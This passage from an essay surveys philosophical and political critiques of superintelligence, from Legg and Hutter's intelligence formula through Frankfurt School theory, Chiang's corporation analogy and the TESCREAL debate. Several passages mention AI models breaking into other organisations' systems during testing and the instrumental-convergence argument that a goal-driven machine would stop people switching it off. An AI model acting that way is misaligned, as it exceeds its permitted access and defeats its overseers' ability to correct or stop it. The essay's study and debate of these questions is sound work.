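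On this view, the claim that AI surpasses humans is incomplete unless it specifies which humans, and with which tools. The ITWeb column asks whether the intelligence people praise belongs to the model alone or to the whole system of data centres, training data and staff who correct its errors. A fair comparison would presumably allow humans their libraries, instruments and colleagues too. If solving a public problem includes deciding together what counts as a solution, a machine that imposed an excellent plan would be doing a different job from citizens.

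Bostrom can accept much of this. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out in *Unsocial Intelligence*, he already compares machines with the combined intellectual capability of humanity, and he counts firms and academic communities as ways of increasing intelligence. The relational view therefore raises the standard a machine would have to meet, but doesn't make it impossible to meet, since machines can also join organisations or form their own. The point about public decisions still holds, because people may care about having a say even if somebody else would choose better.

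### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence without relying on human tests. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) surveys psychologists' definitions and draws out a common core: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They wanted to capture the difference between Garry Kasparov, who would still play formidable chess if the rules changed, and IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which would be useless without human help. Their formula is:

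Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. A game of guessing coin tosses is one example.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
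- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Every extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and an 11-bit one has half that.
- Σ adds up the weighted rewards, and the total, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

This scale applies to people as well as machines, and it was not designed to rank races or classes. It shows that intelligence can be coherently defined as a single quantity. However, nobody can calculate that quantity exactly, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Joel Veness concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that the definition is "not suitable for evaluating real-world agents directly".

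Another problem is that Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, because they want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their focus on how well an agent makes decisions but rejects their reason for the weighting.

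A more serious problem is that the choice of reference computer can almost reverse the ranking, as Hutter himself proved with Leike in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). Changing the computer adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, but even 20 extra bits reduce an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. One can choose a computer on which a very short program describes a world that punishes an agent forever for doing anything. That world gets so much weight that "do nothing" scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter call such computers unnatural, but they know of no accepted test for a natural one.

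Even the general approach is open to dispute. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) also discusses a definition by Wang, who requires a system to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". The top scorer on Legg and Hutter's scale is AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run, and it probably wouldn't count as intelligent at all under Wang's definition. So there are many possible scales, and we can't use mathematics to choose among them.

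### Scores that rise together

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this to a hidden general factor, *g*. If AI models show the same pattern across benchmarks, a single number could summarise their abilities reasonably well, and the choice of benchmarks wouldn't matter much. José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues looked for such a factor in 2021 by applying factor analysis, the statistical method behind *g*, to the results of machine experiments.

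A strong correlation among test scores would justify calling one model more capable than another, at least on tasks like those in the tests. *Unsocial Intelligence* objects that factor analysis can show that a common cause is possible but can't rule out other explanations. For example, scores might rise together because developers spend more on every skill at once. Using a single number only to summarize the scores avoids this objection, but the summary covers only what the tests cover. A correlation among models also doesn't put people on the same scale, since a model and a person could have the same average score and be good at entirely different things.

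### Danger without a ranking

The usual definition of superintelligence doesn't need a single scale, because one can check domain by domain whether a machine exceeds the best human minds. A machine that beat everyone at chemistry, programming, persuasion and strategy would rank above humans across those fields regardless of how they were weighted. The weights matter when a machine is ahead in some domains and behind in others. Bostrom denies that superintelligence requires "general" intelligence, and Good's intelligence explosion depends mainly on one skill, designing machines.

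*Unsocial Intelligence* raises a different objection, that Bostrom counts only skill at achieving goals as intelligence and leaves out the ability to judge which goals are worth having. Under a broader definition, we could call his best-known example, a machine whose goal is to fill the world with paperclips, stupid, but it would be just as dangerous. A system can also do serious harm without ranking above anyone in intelligence. According to the ITWeb column, giving an unreliable system access and authority with too little oversight may be enough.

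A government could restrict particular abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, without deciding whether a system is superintelligent. It would still have to choose which abilities to restrict, and critics can fairly ask who makes that choice. They can also reject Aristotle's inference that superior reason confers a right to rule, because owning a machine that outperformed everyone wouldn't entitle anyone to decide how other people live.

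## Superintelligence as ideology in critical theory

Company leaders often argue that technology and competition leave them no choice, and rarely claim a right to decide how other people live. The first argument is harder to dispute because nobody appears to be giving orders. Philosophers of the Frankfurt School have studied justifications like this since the 1930s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* describes their work as a combination of philosophy and social science with the practical aim of furthering emancipation.

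In critical theory, an ideology is a set of ideas that helps sustain domination, often by making an arrangement that benefits a few people look natural or unavoidable. In ideology critique, scholars try to work out how the ideas have that effect. A critic of the superintelligence story would therefore ask which questions people stop asking once they believe it.

### Instrumental reason

Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment* in exile in the United States during the Second World War to explain how societies that prized reason could sink into barbarism. They argued that the drive to master nature through calculation had narrowed people's idea of reason to instrumental reason, in which people choose efficient means without examining the ends. Someone reasoning this way might calculate the fastest way to clear a forest without considering whether to clear it. In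 *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), Horkheimer contrasted instrumental reason with an older conception of reason that included judging whether an end was worth pursuing.

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg gives schools as an example in *Critical Constructivism*. Schools used to rely on teachers to judge whether pupils were learning. Once officials redefine education as test scores and rankings, administrators can manage the numbers without consulting teachers, and they can do their job well while being indifferent to education.

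Horkheimer complained that modern people had come to think of reason as nothing more than skill at reaching goals. Bostrom's paperclip machine is an extreme case of this, since it has unlimited skill and never questions its goal. Bostrom isn't recommending such a mind, but a reader of Horkheimer might wonder why Bostrom looks for it in a future machine when some institutions already behave this way.

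### Political choices presented as technical necessities

Herbert Marcuse, another member of the school, argued that technology itself carries political choices. Oraldi (2023) explains in *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory* that Marcuse saw technology as a "historical-social project" that reflects what a society's ruling interests intend to do with people and things. The assembly line, for example, raises output partly by setting the pace of work and reducing the skill each worker needs, which gives managers control over people as well as materials. In a workers' cooperative, where people share the proceeds and discipline themselves, the same machine might not count as progress.

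Jürgen Habermas disagreed with Marcuse about technology but shared his worry about politics. In a 1968 essay he distinguished "work", in which people look for the right means to a given end, from "interaction", in which they try to understand one another. He thought technology belongs to work and always will. He warned of "technocratic consciousness", a habit of treating questions about how to live together as technical problems. Efficiency then becomes the only test of a solution. Governments concentrate on keeping the economy running, experts handle the details, and citizens have less and less to discuss.

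Feenberg's *Democratic Rationalization* describes an older example, in which factory owners presented a choice about whom to employ as a technical requirement. When the British Parliament debated limits on the working hours of women and children in 1844, the owners said their machines required child workers and predicted poverty, unemployment and defeat by foreign competitors. Sir James Graham, who spoke for their side, warned that "in the close race of competition" a shorter day would be fatal. Parliament eventually imposed limits. Children went to school and returned to the labour market with more skill, and engineers designed machines for the workers now available.

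### Alignment as an engineering problem

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. When researchers treat this as an engineering problem, they specify good behaviour, turn the specification into something measurable, such as a reward function, and train a model until it scores well. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to stay neutral on abortion. Its engineers can count how often the model takes a side and train it until the number falls. They can do this without asking who decided on neutrality or who decides what counts as a neutral answer.

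Habermas would say that the company has treated a matter for interaction as if it were work. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) similarly complains that most alignment research examines how to encode values but hardly addresses whose values. It adds that presenting misaligned AI as a danger to human survival helps developers evade accountability.

*Propaganda is all you need* (2024) argues that language models express the ideology of the ruling class. It reports that models from the French company Mistral lean slightly further left than the GPT and Claude families, and attributes this to French politics. The difference suggests that a model's "neutral" position depends on where developers build it. But it is weak evidence that models express a ruling class's ideology, because they also learn from text by millions of people outside that class.

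Alignment researchers have considered the question of values. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that most technical discussion imagines one person with one AI agent, and calls for serious thought about aligning AI with a whole society. The complaint is therefore about how much attention the question gets. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that adding a moral question to the technical one still isn't enough. Both questions concern a system's objectives, but alignment can also fail because of who has information about the system or whose interests it serves. For example, a company could choose excellent values and encode them perfectly, but still prevent outsiders from checking that it had done so.

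The engineering is still necessary. If nobody can reliably get a model to follow a specification, one written by a citizens' assembly will be no more effective than one written by a company. Critical scholars sometimes have little to say about that problem. *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic* (2024), which criticises the field from within, asks whom these scholars are trying to persuade if their main message is that technology is bad, since their colleagues already believe it is political. It recommends more openness towards the technical disciplines.

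### Chiang's runaway corporation

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made the best-known version of the argument that fear of superintelligence is a projection. His BuzzFeed News essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) opens with Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that keeps improving itself until it destroys civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang writes that most people find this absurd, but that technologists take it seriously because they already know organisations that behave this way.

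Chiang compares the machine with a technology start-up. Both pursue one goal without regard for the consequences, grow exponentially and try to eliminate their competitors. Both also escape outside control. People who predict dangerous AI say that nobody could switch it off, and Chiang points out that governments had left the internet almost entirely unregulated. One of his examples is Uber, which needed more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

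The machine and the corporation both lack what psychologists call insight, the ability to recognise patterns in one's own behaviour. Chiang used to find it odd that a machine could be clever enough to solve any problem but unable to ask whether its plan was a good idea. Then he realised that corporations have the same defect. The people who run them are presumably capable of insight, but under capitalism they learn to replace their own judgement with "whatever the market decides".

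Chiang thinks technologists' fears of superintelligence are probably genuine, but he denies that they reflect a real threat. He doesn't accuse the companies of inventing the danger to distract the public, and notes that Mark Zuckerberg, who would have had good reason to do so, was complacent about AI. In Chiang's view, the fears show that technologists can't imagine moderation as a virtue, so they have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He wants companies to rethink how they practise capitalism, without giving it up.

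An essay published by Common Dreams in 2026 revives the argument after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that an AI model broke into another organisation's systems during testing. It calls the nightmare of superintelligence "a portrait of the boardroom with the clock speed turned up". Chiang wrote mainly about Silicon Valley, but this essay covers five centuries of Western capitalism, including the slave trade and the famines in Ireland and Bengal, as well as films such as *2001* and *The Terminator*. It argues that people expect a greater intelligence to extract more because they have learned to think of intelligence as skill at extraction. The essay accepts that AI is already doing harm and asks readers to imagine an intelligence more restrained and generous than ours.

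The two essays attribute the problem to how people think. Feenberg's reading of Marx gives a reason to doubt that better thinking would be enough. On that reading, competition forces owners to behave in certain ways or go out of business, whatever their motives. An executive who gained the insight Chiang hopes for might lose to a competitor without it.

### Whether the resemblance shows anything about machines

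The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He agrees that corporations resemble hypothetical superintelligences, because both are optimisers, systems that push relentlessly towards a goal. But he can't see how this makes superintelligent machines less likely. Stars resemble fusion power plants because the same process drives both, and nobody concludes from this that engineers will never build a fusion plant.

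Alexander also thinks a determined critic can find a projection anywhere. Such a critic could argue that Einstein, a superstar whose fame attracted resources to physics, imagined black holes in his own image. Alexander says Chiang has the history wrong, because Bostrom at Oxford and Yudkowsky, who Alexander thinks was then in Chicago, developed the theory before Silicon Valley took an interest.

Chiang's argument is somewhat persuasive as an explanation of why people believe in the danger. If billionaires fear superintelligence only because it resembles their own companies, their fear is no evidence that the danger is real, and we should give their opinion less weight. But this doesn't affect arguments that anyone can check, such as Bostrom's claim that very different goals lead to the same sub-goals.

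Chiang also makes an argument about machines rather than billionaires. He says superintelligence is so poorly defined that one could equally well imagine a harmless mathematician who spends all its time on theorems. The standard reply is instrumental convergence. A mathematician with no other goal could prove more theorems with more computers, and would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. That reply depends on the machine having a fixed and overwhelming goal, which Bostrom assumes but doesn't prove. Chiang later argued directly against the intelligence explosion in an article for the New Yorker, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*.

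If corporations are misaligned optimisers, the comparison may even support the worry about machines. Alexander observes that Facebook consists of people who know that users value offline friendships, yet the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. So a system can contain a good understanding of human values and still not pursue them. Corporations also show how hard it is to correct a powerful optimiser once people depend on it, even one that has to obey the law and employ people.

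The analogy between corporations and superintelligent machines also gives some grounds for hope. A corporation needs workers, customers and courts, and each of them can refuse to cooperate. Reformers got children out of the factories this way, so anyone who uses the analogy to argue that machines are dangerous should also accept that people have sometimes restrained corporations. But a machine that could do without human help would lack those weak points, and we can't infer from the history of corporations whether similar methods would work on it. Those who find the analogy reassuring therefore need to explain why a machine would depend on people as a corporation does.

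### A study using Habermas's three tests

Habermas later developed a theory of honest communication that critics can apply to warnings about AI. When people try to reach an understanding, he argued, each speaker implicitly makes three claims:

- *truth*, that what the speaker takes for granted about the world is correct
- *truthfulness*, that the speaker means it
- *rightness*, that it fits norms the listeners can accept as legitimate

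If one of these claims fails, listeners can reject the statement as strategic, an attempt to get a result by means other than a better argument.

Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024), in *Talking existential risk into being*, apply these tests to the claim that AI surpassing human intelligence is possible, perhaps inevitable, and could cause human extinction if nobody controls it. Their examples, which they didn't sample systematically, include the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, British AI policy, a United Nations speech by the UK's then deputy prime minister Oliver Dowden, and the public conduct of Altman and Musk.

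On truth, they conclude that the claim lacks scientific validity. They think it depends on reductionism, the view that the physical parts of the brain can fully explain the mind. They ask whether anyone could explain the 2008 financial crisis in terms of atoms. Following the philosopher Peter Hacker and the neuroscientist Max Bennett, they call it a fallacy to credit a brain with seeing or knowing, which only a whole person can do. They also say that understanding comes from having a body and living among other people.

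Probably nobody could, but bankers caused the crisis without that explanation. Engineers likewise don't need a theory of how minds arise from matter to build a machine that does damage. The break-ins that the three companies disclosed in 2026 were nothing like an extinction, but they show that a system can cause harm its developers didn't intend, whether or not it understands anything. Westerstrand and colleagues' claim that AI can't pose an existential risk by itself, any more than other material objects can, is hard to maintain about software that takes actions nobody asked for.

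They are more cautious about truthfulness. They find strong signs that sincerity is often lacking, noting that Altman warned about AI while building it, and that OpenAI publicly supported regulation while lobbying to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. They acknowledge that they can't see into anyone's mind and that some people who give the warning believe it. In their conclusion, though, they write that the argument itself fails on truthfulness. That can't be right, because only speakers can be sincere or insincere, and an honest person and a liar can make the same argument.

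On rightness, they conclude that the warning is legitimate only for people who accept Western liberal individualism and a form of utilitarianism that would risk a great deal for a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. They associate it with longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a leading moral priority. But a person who rejects longtermism and cares only about people alive today still has a strong reason to oppose human extinction.

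Part of their case holds despite these objections. Even if the danger of extinction is real, the British government used poor ways to decide what to do about it. Habermas thought that a norm is acceptable only if everyone it affects could agree to it in open debate, and the British debate was far from open. Dowden described the danger as an "expert consensus", although many experts disagree. He also told the United Nations that companies and countries had entered a global race, much as Graham had told Parliament in 1844. The government put a technology investor in charge of its AI task force and closed its independent advisory board on AI ethics.

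Westerstrand and colleagues recommend shifting public discussion from extinction to rational and transparent communication about AI. They want funding and research to go to concerns they consider justified, such as discrimination, disinformation and excessive trust in automated systems. They also call for deliberation about whether Western norms should govern technology used worldwide, but don't design a procedure for it.

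### Function instead of truth

A critical theorist can avoid much of this trouble by not claiming that the warnings are false. Some commenters at Slate Star Codex defended Chiang this way, saying that his real subject was the danger of capitalism and that Alexander had missed the point. Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, says explicitly that he is concerned with the story companies tell about AI rather than with AI development itself. He argues that optimists and pessimists both treat technology as a force beyond human control, and that this helps corporations establish themselves as the highest authority over social life.

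Sociologists of science follow a similar rule, which Feenberg calls the principle of symmetry, and look for social explanations of a belief whether it is true or false. The factory owners of 1844 were right that they had foreign competitors, but mentioning competition still helped them keep children at work because it made a law look futile. Superintelligence could likewise be a real danger while talk of it leads people to leave decisions to the companies.

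This is a sound reply to Alexander, but a claim about the story's function also needs evidence that believing the story makes people less likely to challenge those in power. Sometimes it seems to have the opposite effect. According to Common Dreams, Sanders ranks loss of control above every other danger from AI, and he also criticises the rich and powerful people who are building it. The bill he introduced with Casar would ban superintelligence. Habermas expected technocratic thinking to take questions out of politics, but in this case the fear of superintelligence has brought a question into political debate.

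The reply also limits what critics can recommend, because advising a government to spend less on preventing extinction requires some view of how likely extinction is. When Westerstrand and colleagues recommend moving money and attention elsewhere, they rely on their judgment about whether the narrative is true, which is one of the weaker parts of the study.

Other writers on the left accept the danger and criticise the system that produces it. Links' *The silent bomb*, a Marxist essay from 2026, treats loss of control as a serious risk and blames private ownership and competition. It cites AI companies' recent statements that they can't slow down alone without losing to their rivals. *my cover story in jacobin on ai capitalism and the x risk*, by a contributor to the socialist magazine, expresses concern that the left is giving up a chance to shape the technology by not engaging with it seriously.

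### Feenberg's democratic rationalization

Feenberg thinks that users and citizens can redesign technology as well as criticise it. He takes the word "rationalization" from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it to describe the growth of calculation and control in modern life and feared that it would end in an "iron cage" of bureaucracy. If Weber was right, people can only submit to efficient hierarchies or rebel against reason. Feenberg argues that they can also make technology more rational by adapting it to needs that its designers ignored. He calls this *democratic rationalization*.

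His argument depends on there being more than one workable design. In the nineteenth century, for example, some bicycles had a high front wheel for speed and others had equal wheels for safety. The two designs served different riders and shared the market for years, although the high-wheeler now looks like a primitive stage. Technical criteria alone didn't decide which design would win.

Social decisions become part of a technology's design, in what Feenberg calls the technical code. American steamboat boilers often exploded in the early nineteenth century. Philadelphia asked experts for advice in 1816, but owners complained about the cost of safer boilers, and Congress didn't pass effective laws until 1852. About 5,000 people died in steamboat accidents in the meantime. Once the law required thicker walls and safety valves, accidents fell sharply. These features soon became part of what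 people meant by a proper boiler, and they stopped thinking of safety as an added expense.

Users can also change a technology without waiting for a law. The French telephone company created the Minitel, a small home terminal, to give households access to databases. Many users preferred to chat with strangers, often in search of sex, and turned an information service into a means of communication. AIDS patients challenged the rules that kept them out of trials of experimental drugs. They succeeded, Feenberg argues, because the gay rights movement had organised many of them before doctors identified the disease.

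Habermas had more modest hopes for technology. He wanted to revive public debate and keep technical thinking within its proper limits. Feenberg wants the public to debate how technologies are designed as well. Oraldi takes a position between them, arguing that humans have always used tools to control their surroundings but that this doesn't make any particular tool politically neutral.

AI may be harder to redesign than a Minitel service. Users can find new purposes for a chatbot, but they can't change a model that runs on a company's servers if the company objects. *Can Democracy Survive AI?* (Neff, 2025) argues that AI has inherent tendencies towards centralisation and control. Feenberg would presumably answer that people once said the same of factories. An essay in Boston Review (2024) argues that people who accept today's AI and people who reject it both treat it as the only possible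 kind, and make little effort to imagine another.

The boiler case also shows a limit of Feenberg's approach. Americans could reach a safe design through decades of explosions because no single explosion threatened the whole country, so people could learn from each one. A society can deal with biased software or bad working conditions in the same way, but it couldn't do this after losing control of a superintelligent machine. People who want to democratise AI therefore also need to know whether that danger is real.

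## The TESCREAL argument about origins and values

Many of the people who most fear losing control of a superintelligent machine belong to the same few communities as people trying to build one. Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, think this overlap is not a coincidence. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they argue that the goal of building AGI grew out of twentieth-century eugenics, and that the people pursuing it have inherited some of the eugenicists' values.

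The letters of TESCREAL stand for these movements:

- *Transhumanists* want people to use technology to become so much smarter, healthier and longer-lived that they count as "posthuman".
- *Extropians* were the first organised transhumanists. They founded the Extropy Institute in 1988, favoured free markets and expected intelligence and order to grow without limit.
- *Singularitarians*, such as Kurzweil, expect superintelligence in the medium term.
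- *Cosmists* want humans and sentient machines to spread through space and re-engineer the universe. Gebru and Torres mean the modern version, from a 2010 manifesto by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, more than its nineteenth-century Russian predecessor.
- *Rationalists*, in this sense, belong to a community that formed around LessWrong, a blog Yudkowsky started in 2009, and try to reason with fewer biases.
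- *Effective altruists* use evidence and calculation to do as much good as they can with limited resources.
- *Longtermists* give priority to improving the far future.

The acronym began as a way to save space. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres recalls that listing everyone's affiliations had made the draft unmanageable. Bostrom, for example, is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, ran an Oxford institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and helped found longtermism.

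### From eugenics to AGI

The paper's argument has five steps.

1. The seven movements share leaders, funders and institutions, so it makes sense to study them as one bundle.
2. Through transhumanism, they descend from twentieth-century eugenics and keep some of its attitudes.
3. They share the hope of a posthuman utopia, which AGI would help to bring about.
4. People with these beliefs founded, funded and set the goals of the leading AGI companies.
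5. The resulting race harms marginalised people now, while talk of saving humanity helps the companies avoid blame.

According to Jaiswal (2025), Gebru and Torres's *The TESCREAL Bundle* relies on writings by leading figures, investigative reporting about projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. These sources document the shared membership well. Yudkowsky, for instance, was an active Extropian before he founded the Singularity Institute and LessWrong. The evidence is thinnest for cosmism. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of the paper, names only Goertzel as a leading cosmist. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has joked that he is apparently great friends with cosmists but has never met one.

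Gebru and Torres link transhumanism to eugenics through Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Huxley hoped that the human species could "transcend itself" by controlling heredity, and he became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959. Gebru and Torres interpret modern transhumanism as a "second wave" of eugenics. In their account, the first wave tried to change who had children, which would take many generations, while the second aims to improve people within one generation through genetic engineering and other technologies.

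Both waves aim to improve human beings, but that may not be what made eugenics evil. From 1909 to 1979, California forcibly sterilised people it considered unfit, which is nothing like an adult choosing a treatment to improve her memory. Torres replies that a supposedly liberal eugenics would restrict freedom in practice. Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* goes further and predicts that if powerful people in rich countries carried out the longtermist programme, the result would be nearly indistinguishable from what the old eugenicists wanted. These are predictions about policy, which Julian Huxley's biography can't confirm.

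Gebru and Torres cite more direct evidence that some of the old attitudes survived. In messages from 1996, leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk lists "dysgenic pressures", the worry that less intelligent people have more children, although he treated it as a minor danger. The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a scoring system called PELTIV that rated people partly by IQ. Someone with an average IQ of 100 would have lost points, and people working on AI scored higher than people working on poverty or climate change.

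These documents are damning about the people who wrote them. But DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* claims more broadly that racism, ableism and similar attitudes "remain widespread" in the movement to build AGI. Torres describes the first article in the Truthdig series as a catalogue of some of the most shocking instances. Such a catalogue shows that these attitudes exist, but not how common they are. To measure that, someone would have to survey the movements' members and compare them with similar people outside.

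As evidence of a shared utopia, the paper quotes Kurzweil's promise that technology will eradicate illness and Altman's that "we will have unlimited intelligence and energy before the decade is out". Torres argues that accelerationists and people who expect catastrophe want much the same future and differ mainly on how likely AGI is to kill everyone. This argument fits Bostrom and Yudkowsky better than it fits Altman's sentence, which doesn't mention posthumans, since a person can want cheap energy and better medicine without wanting to become posthuman.

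The financial links are easier to check. The investor Peter Thiel gave Yudkowsky's institute more than $1.6 million. DeepMind's founders approached Thiel after the institute's 2010 Singularity Summit, and he became one of their early backers. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, including $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies. Some technology leaders have also openly expressed sympathy with the ideas. Truthdig reports that Musk called longtermism "a close match for my philosophy" (*‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*) and that Andreessen's Twitter profile included "TESCREAList" for a while.

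These movements clearly helped to start the AGI companies, but it is less clear whether they still drive the race. Microsoft's reported investment in OpenAI had reached $10 billion by 2023, more than 300 times Open Philanthropy's grant, and a software company could want a share in a product that gained 100 million users in two months for purely commercial reasons. Some of the links are also rather indirect. Globaia lists $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy under Musk's company xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a separate organisation whose director advises xAI.

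The harms in the last step are real. Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. Meta withdrew the public demo of its Galactica model after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. Gebru and Torres connect such cases to AGI by arguing that general systems are hard to test, and they prefer systems with a defined purpose. They have less evidence that the ideology caused these harms. Companies in many industries outsource unpleasant work to badly paid people, so blaming transhumanism requires showing that a company interested only in profit would have behaved better.

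### The longtermist calculation

Critics fear that longtermism could justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today. The reasoning multiplies a small probability by a very large number of lives. Suppose a government can afford only one of two projects, and that 10¹⁶ people will live in the future if humanity survives.

- A medical programme will certainly save one million people. Its expected value is 1 × 10⁶, or one million lives.
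- A research programme will reduce the risk of human extinction by one in a billion. Its expected value is 10⁻⁹ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁷, or ten million lives.

The research has ten times the expected value, although it will almost certainly make no difference. Larger populations make the comparison more extreme. According to Globaia, Bostrom has estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people. With that figure, reducing the risk by one in 10⁴⁸ would be worth ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive.

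This conclusion depends on several assumptions. A life that never begins must count as a loss comparable to a death, and a digital person must count as much as a biological one. Expected value must remain a good guide even when the probability is minute. One must also know that the research reduces the risk by one in a billion and doesn't increase it by the same amount.

Bostrom has come closest to accepting it, arguing that very small reductions in extinction risk can outweigh the lives of many people who exist now. He also wrote that from the longest perspective even a "giant massacre for man" could be a "small misstep for mankind". The Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill proposed in 2019 that someone evaluating an action may ignore its effects over the first 100 or even 1,000 years.

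Many of their colleagues stop short of this. In Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan explains that philosophers in these movements usually regard such conclusions as paradoxes they would like to escape. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown how hard that is, because anyone who refuses to chase tiny chances of enormous value has to accept other odd conclusions, such as giving up a huge gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. Effective altruists call refusing to follow an argument all the way "getting off the crazy train", and Brennan admits that they struggle to explain why they stop where they do. Some work on preventing pandemics while giving a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets. Open Philanthropy divides its money between helping present and future people.

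Brennan adds that people who worry about AI mostly expect very powerful AI well before 2100 and think the danger is substantial, so they don't rely on tiny probabilities. A 1% chance that it kills everyone would mean about 80 million expected deaths, without counting anyone unborn. Brennan therefore sees the disagreement with Torres as mainly about facts, since a person who thinks AI might cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it with or without longtermism.

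That is a good defence of most people in these movements, but it doesn't show the critics imagined the problem. Gebru recalls someone telling her, after an effective altruism conference more than ten years ago, that even a minuscule chance of a hostile superintelligence made AI the most important thing to work on. Bankman-Fried, once the best-known person earning money to give it away, committed an enormous fraud. Brennan notes that effective altruists universally condemned it. Others in the community doubt he would have done it without their ideas, but nobody has established how much those ideas influenced him.

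*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) warns that longtermist ethics excuses harm in the name of "a supposedly greater tomorrow". One of its examples is Andreessen's claim that slowing AI down is a form of murder. But Andreessen was talking about deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. His argument doesn't depend on digital people or a distant future, so refuting longtermism would not answer it.

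Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, gives a better example of a technical-sounding term that contains contested values. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk includes any permanent failure to reach technological maturity or to spread beyond Earth. A peaceful, equal and sustainable society that chose to stop developing new technology would therefore belong in the same category as one destroyed by nuclear war. Most people would surely distinguish the two. They can object to this definition without knowing anything about eugenics, and while still wanting to prevent extinction.

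### Superintelligence as religion

Several writers besides Horgan have called the singularity a religious vision. The religion scholar Robert Geraci developed the comparison in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. He found that the writings of Moravec and Kurzweil follow a pattern familiar from Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a flawed world gives way to a perfect one and people live on in new bodies. Grba repeats a ruder version of the comparison, "the rapture of the geeks". Gebru and Torres extend it to damnation, since the people who promise paradise also warn that a misaligned AGI will bring doom.

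*Whose Safety?* (2026) uses the comparison to explain why fear of the apocalypse hasn't stopped anyone from building AGI. It argues that the threat spurs believers to build it first. Drawing on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, it adds that the "humanity" they hope to save doesn't really include Black and marginalised people. This part of the comparison is useful because it draws attention to who would be saved and who decides. It may also help explain why the story inspires so much devotion and why it can survive failed predictions, such as Yudkowsky's earlier expectation that the singularity would come in 2025.

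But the resemblance to religion doesn't show that superintelligence is impossible or harmless. A nuclear war would also resemble the Book of Revelation, yet the weapons that could cause one exist. Nor does the resemblance show that believers hold their views on faith. That depends on whether they change their minds when the evidence changes, and Yudkowsky did revise his early confidence that a highly intelligent system would be benevolent. If looking for meaning in improving the world made a movement a religion, most political parties would be religions too. Brennan points out that atheists have long looked for meaning this way and sees nothing sinister in it.

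*ASI as the New God* (2024) focuses more on the people who will use a very capable system than on those who build it. It warns of a "technocratic theocracy" in which the public treats a machine's pronouncements as infallible, especially if one secretive company controls the machine. It suggests critical thinking and transparency as remedies. A system well short of superintelligence could create this danger, whether or not Kurzweil's hopes resemble religious ideas of heaven.

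### Do the movements belong together?

Brennan accepts that the acronym is useful for naming shared assumptions that an outsider might miss. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely and Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres moves from shared assumptions in a debate to shared beliefs, as if anyone who accepts one of the ideologies in the acronym accepted them all. An effective altruist, for example, can worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman.

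Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, writing for the IEET, call TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with mutually exclusive tenets. For example, Extropians thought that free markets should steer the future and that pessimism was self-fulfilling. Yudkowsky now considers doom from near-term AGI more or less certain and wants states to stop it, by military force if necessary. Hughes is a left-wing transhumanist with little sympathy for Extropian economics.

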